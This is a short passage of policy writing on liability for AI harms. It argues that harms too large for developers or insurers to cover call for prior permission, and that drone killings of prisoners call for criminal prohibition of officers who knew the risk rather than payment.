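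Some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. If an AI system could cause $500 billion of damage and its developer is worth $50 billion, the developer can lose at most a tenth of that amount. It will therefore tend to take too many risks, even if the law makes it liable for all the damage. Compulsory insurance would help only if insurers could cover the rest, and they can't easily price an accident that has never happened. In such cases, someone has to be able to refuse permission before the system runs.

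The law should also forbid some actions however much the offender is willing to pay. If an army could pay a fixed sum to settle the deaths of prisoners, it might come to treat the payments as a cost of using drones. Criminal punishment is meant to prevent this, and it requires a person who knew about the danger and could have avoided it. Like the manager of the driverless bus, the officer who approved the drone and saw its test results may well meet this requirement, but a corporal with half a second to approve each target doesn't.
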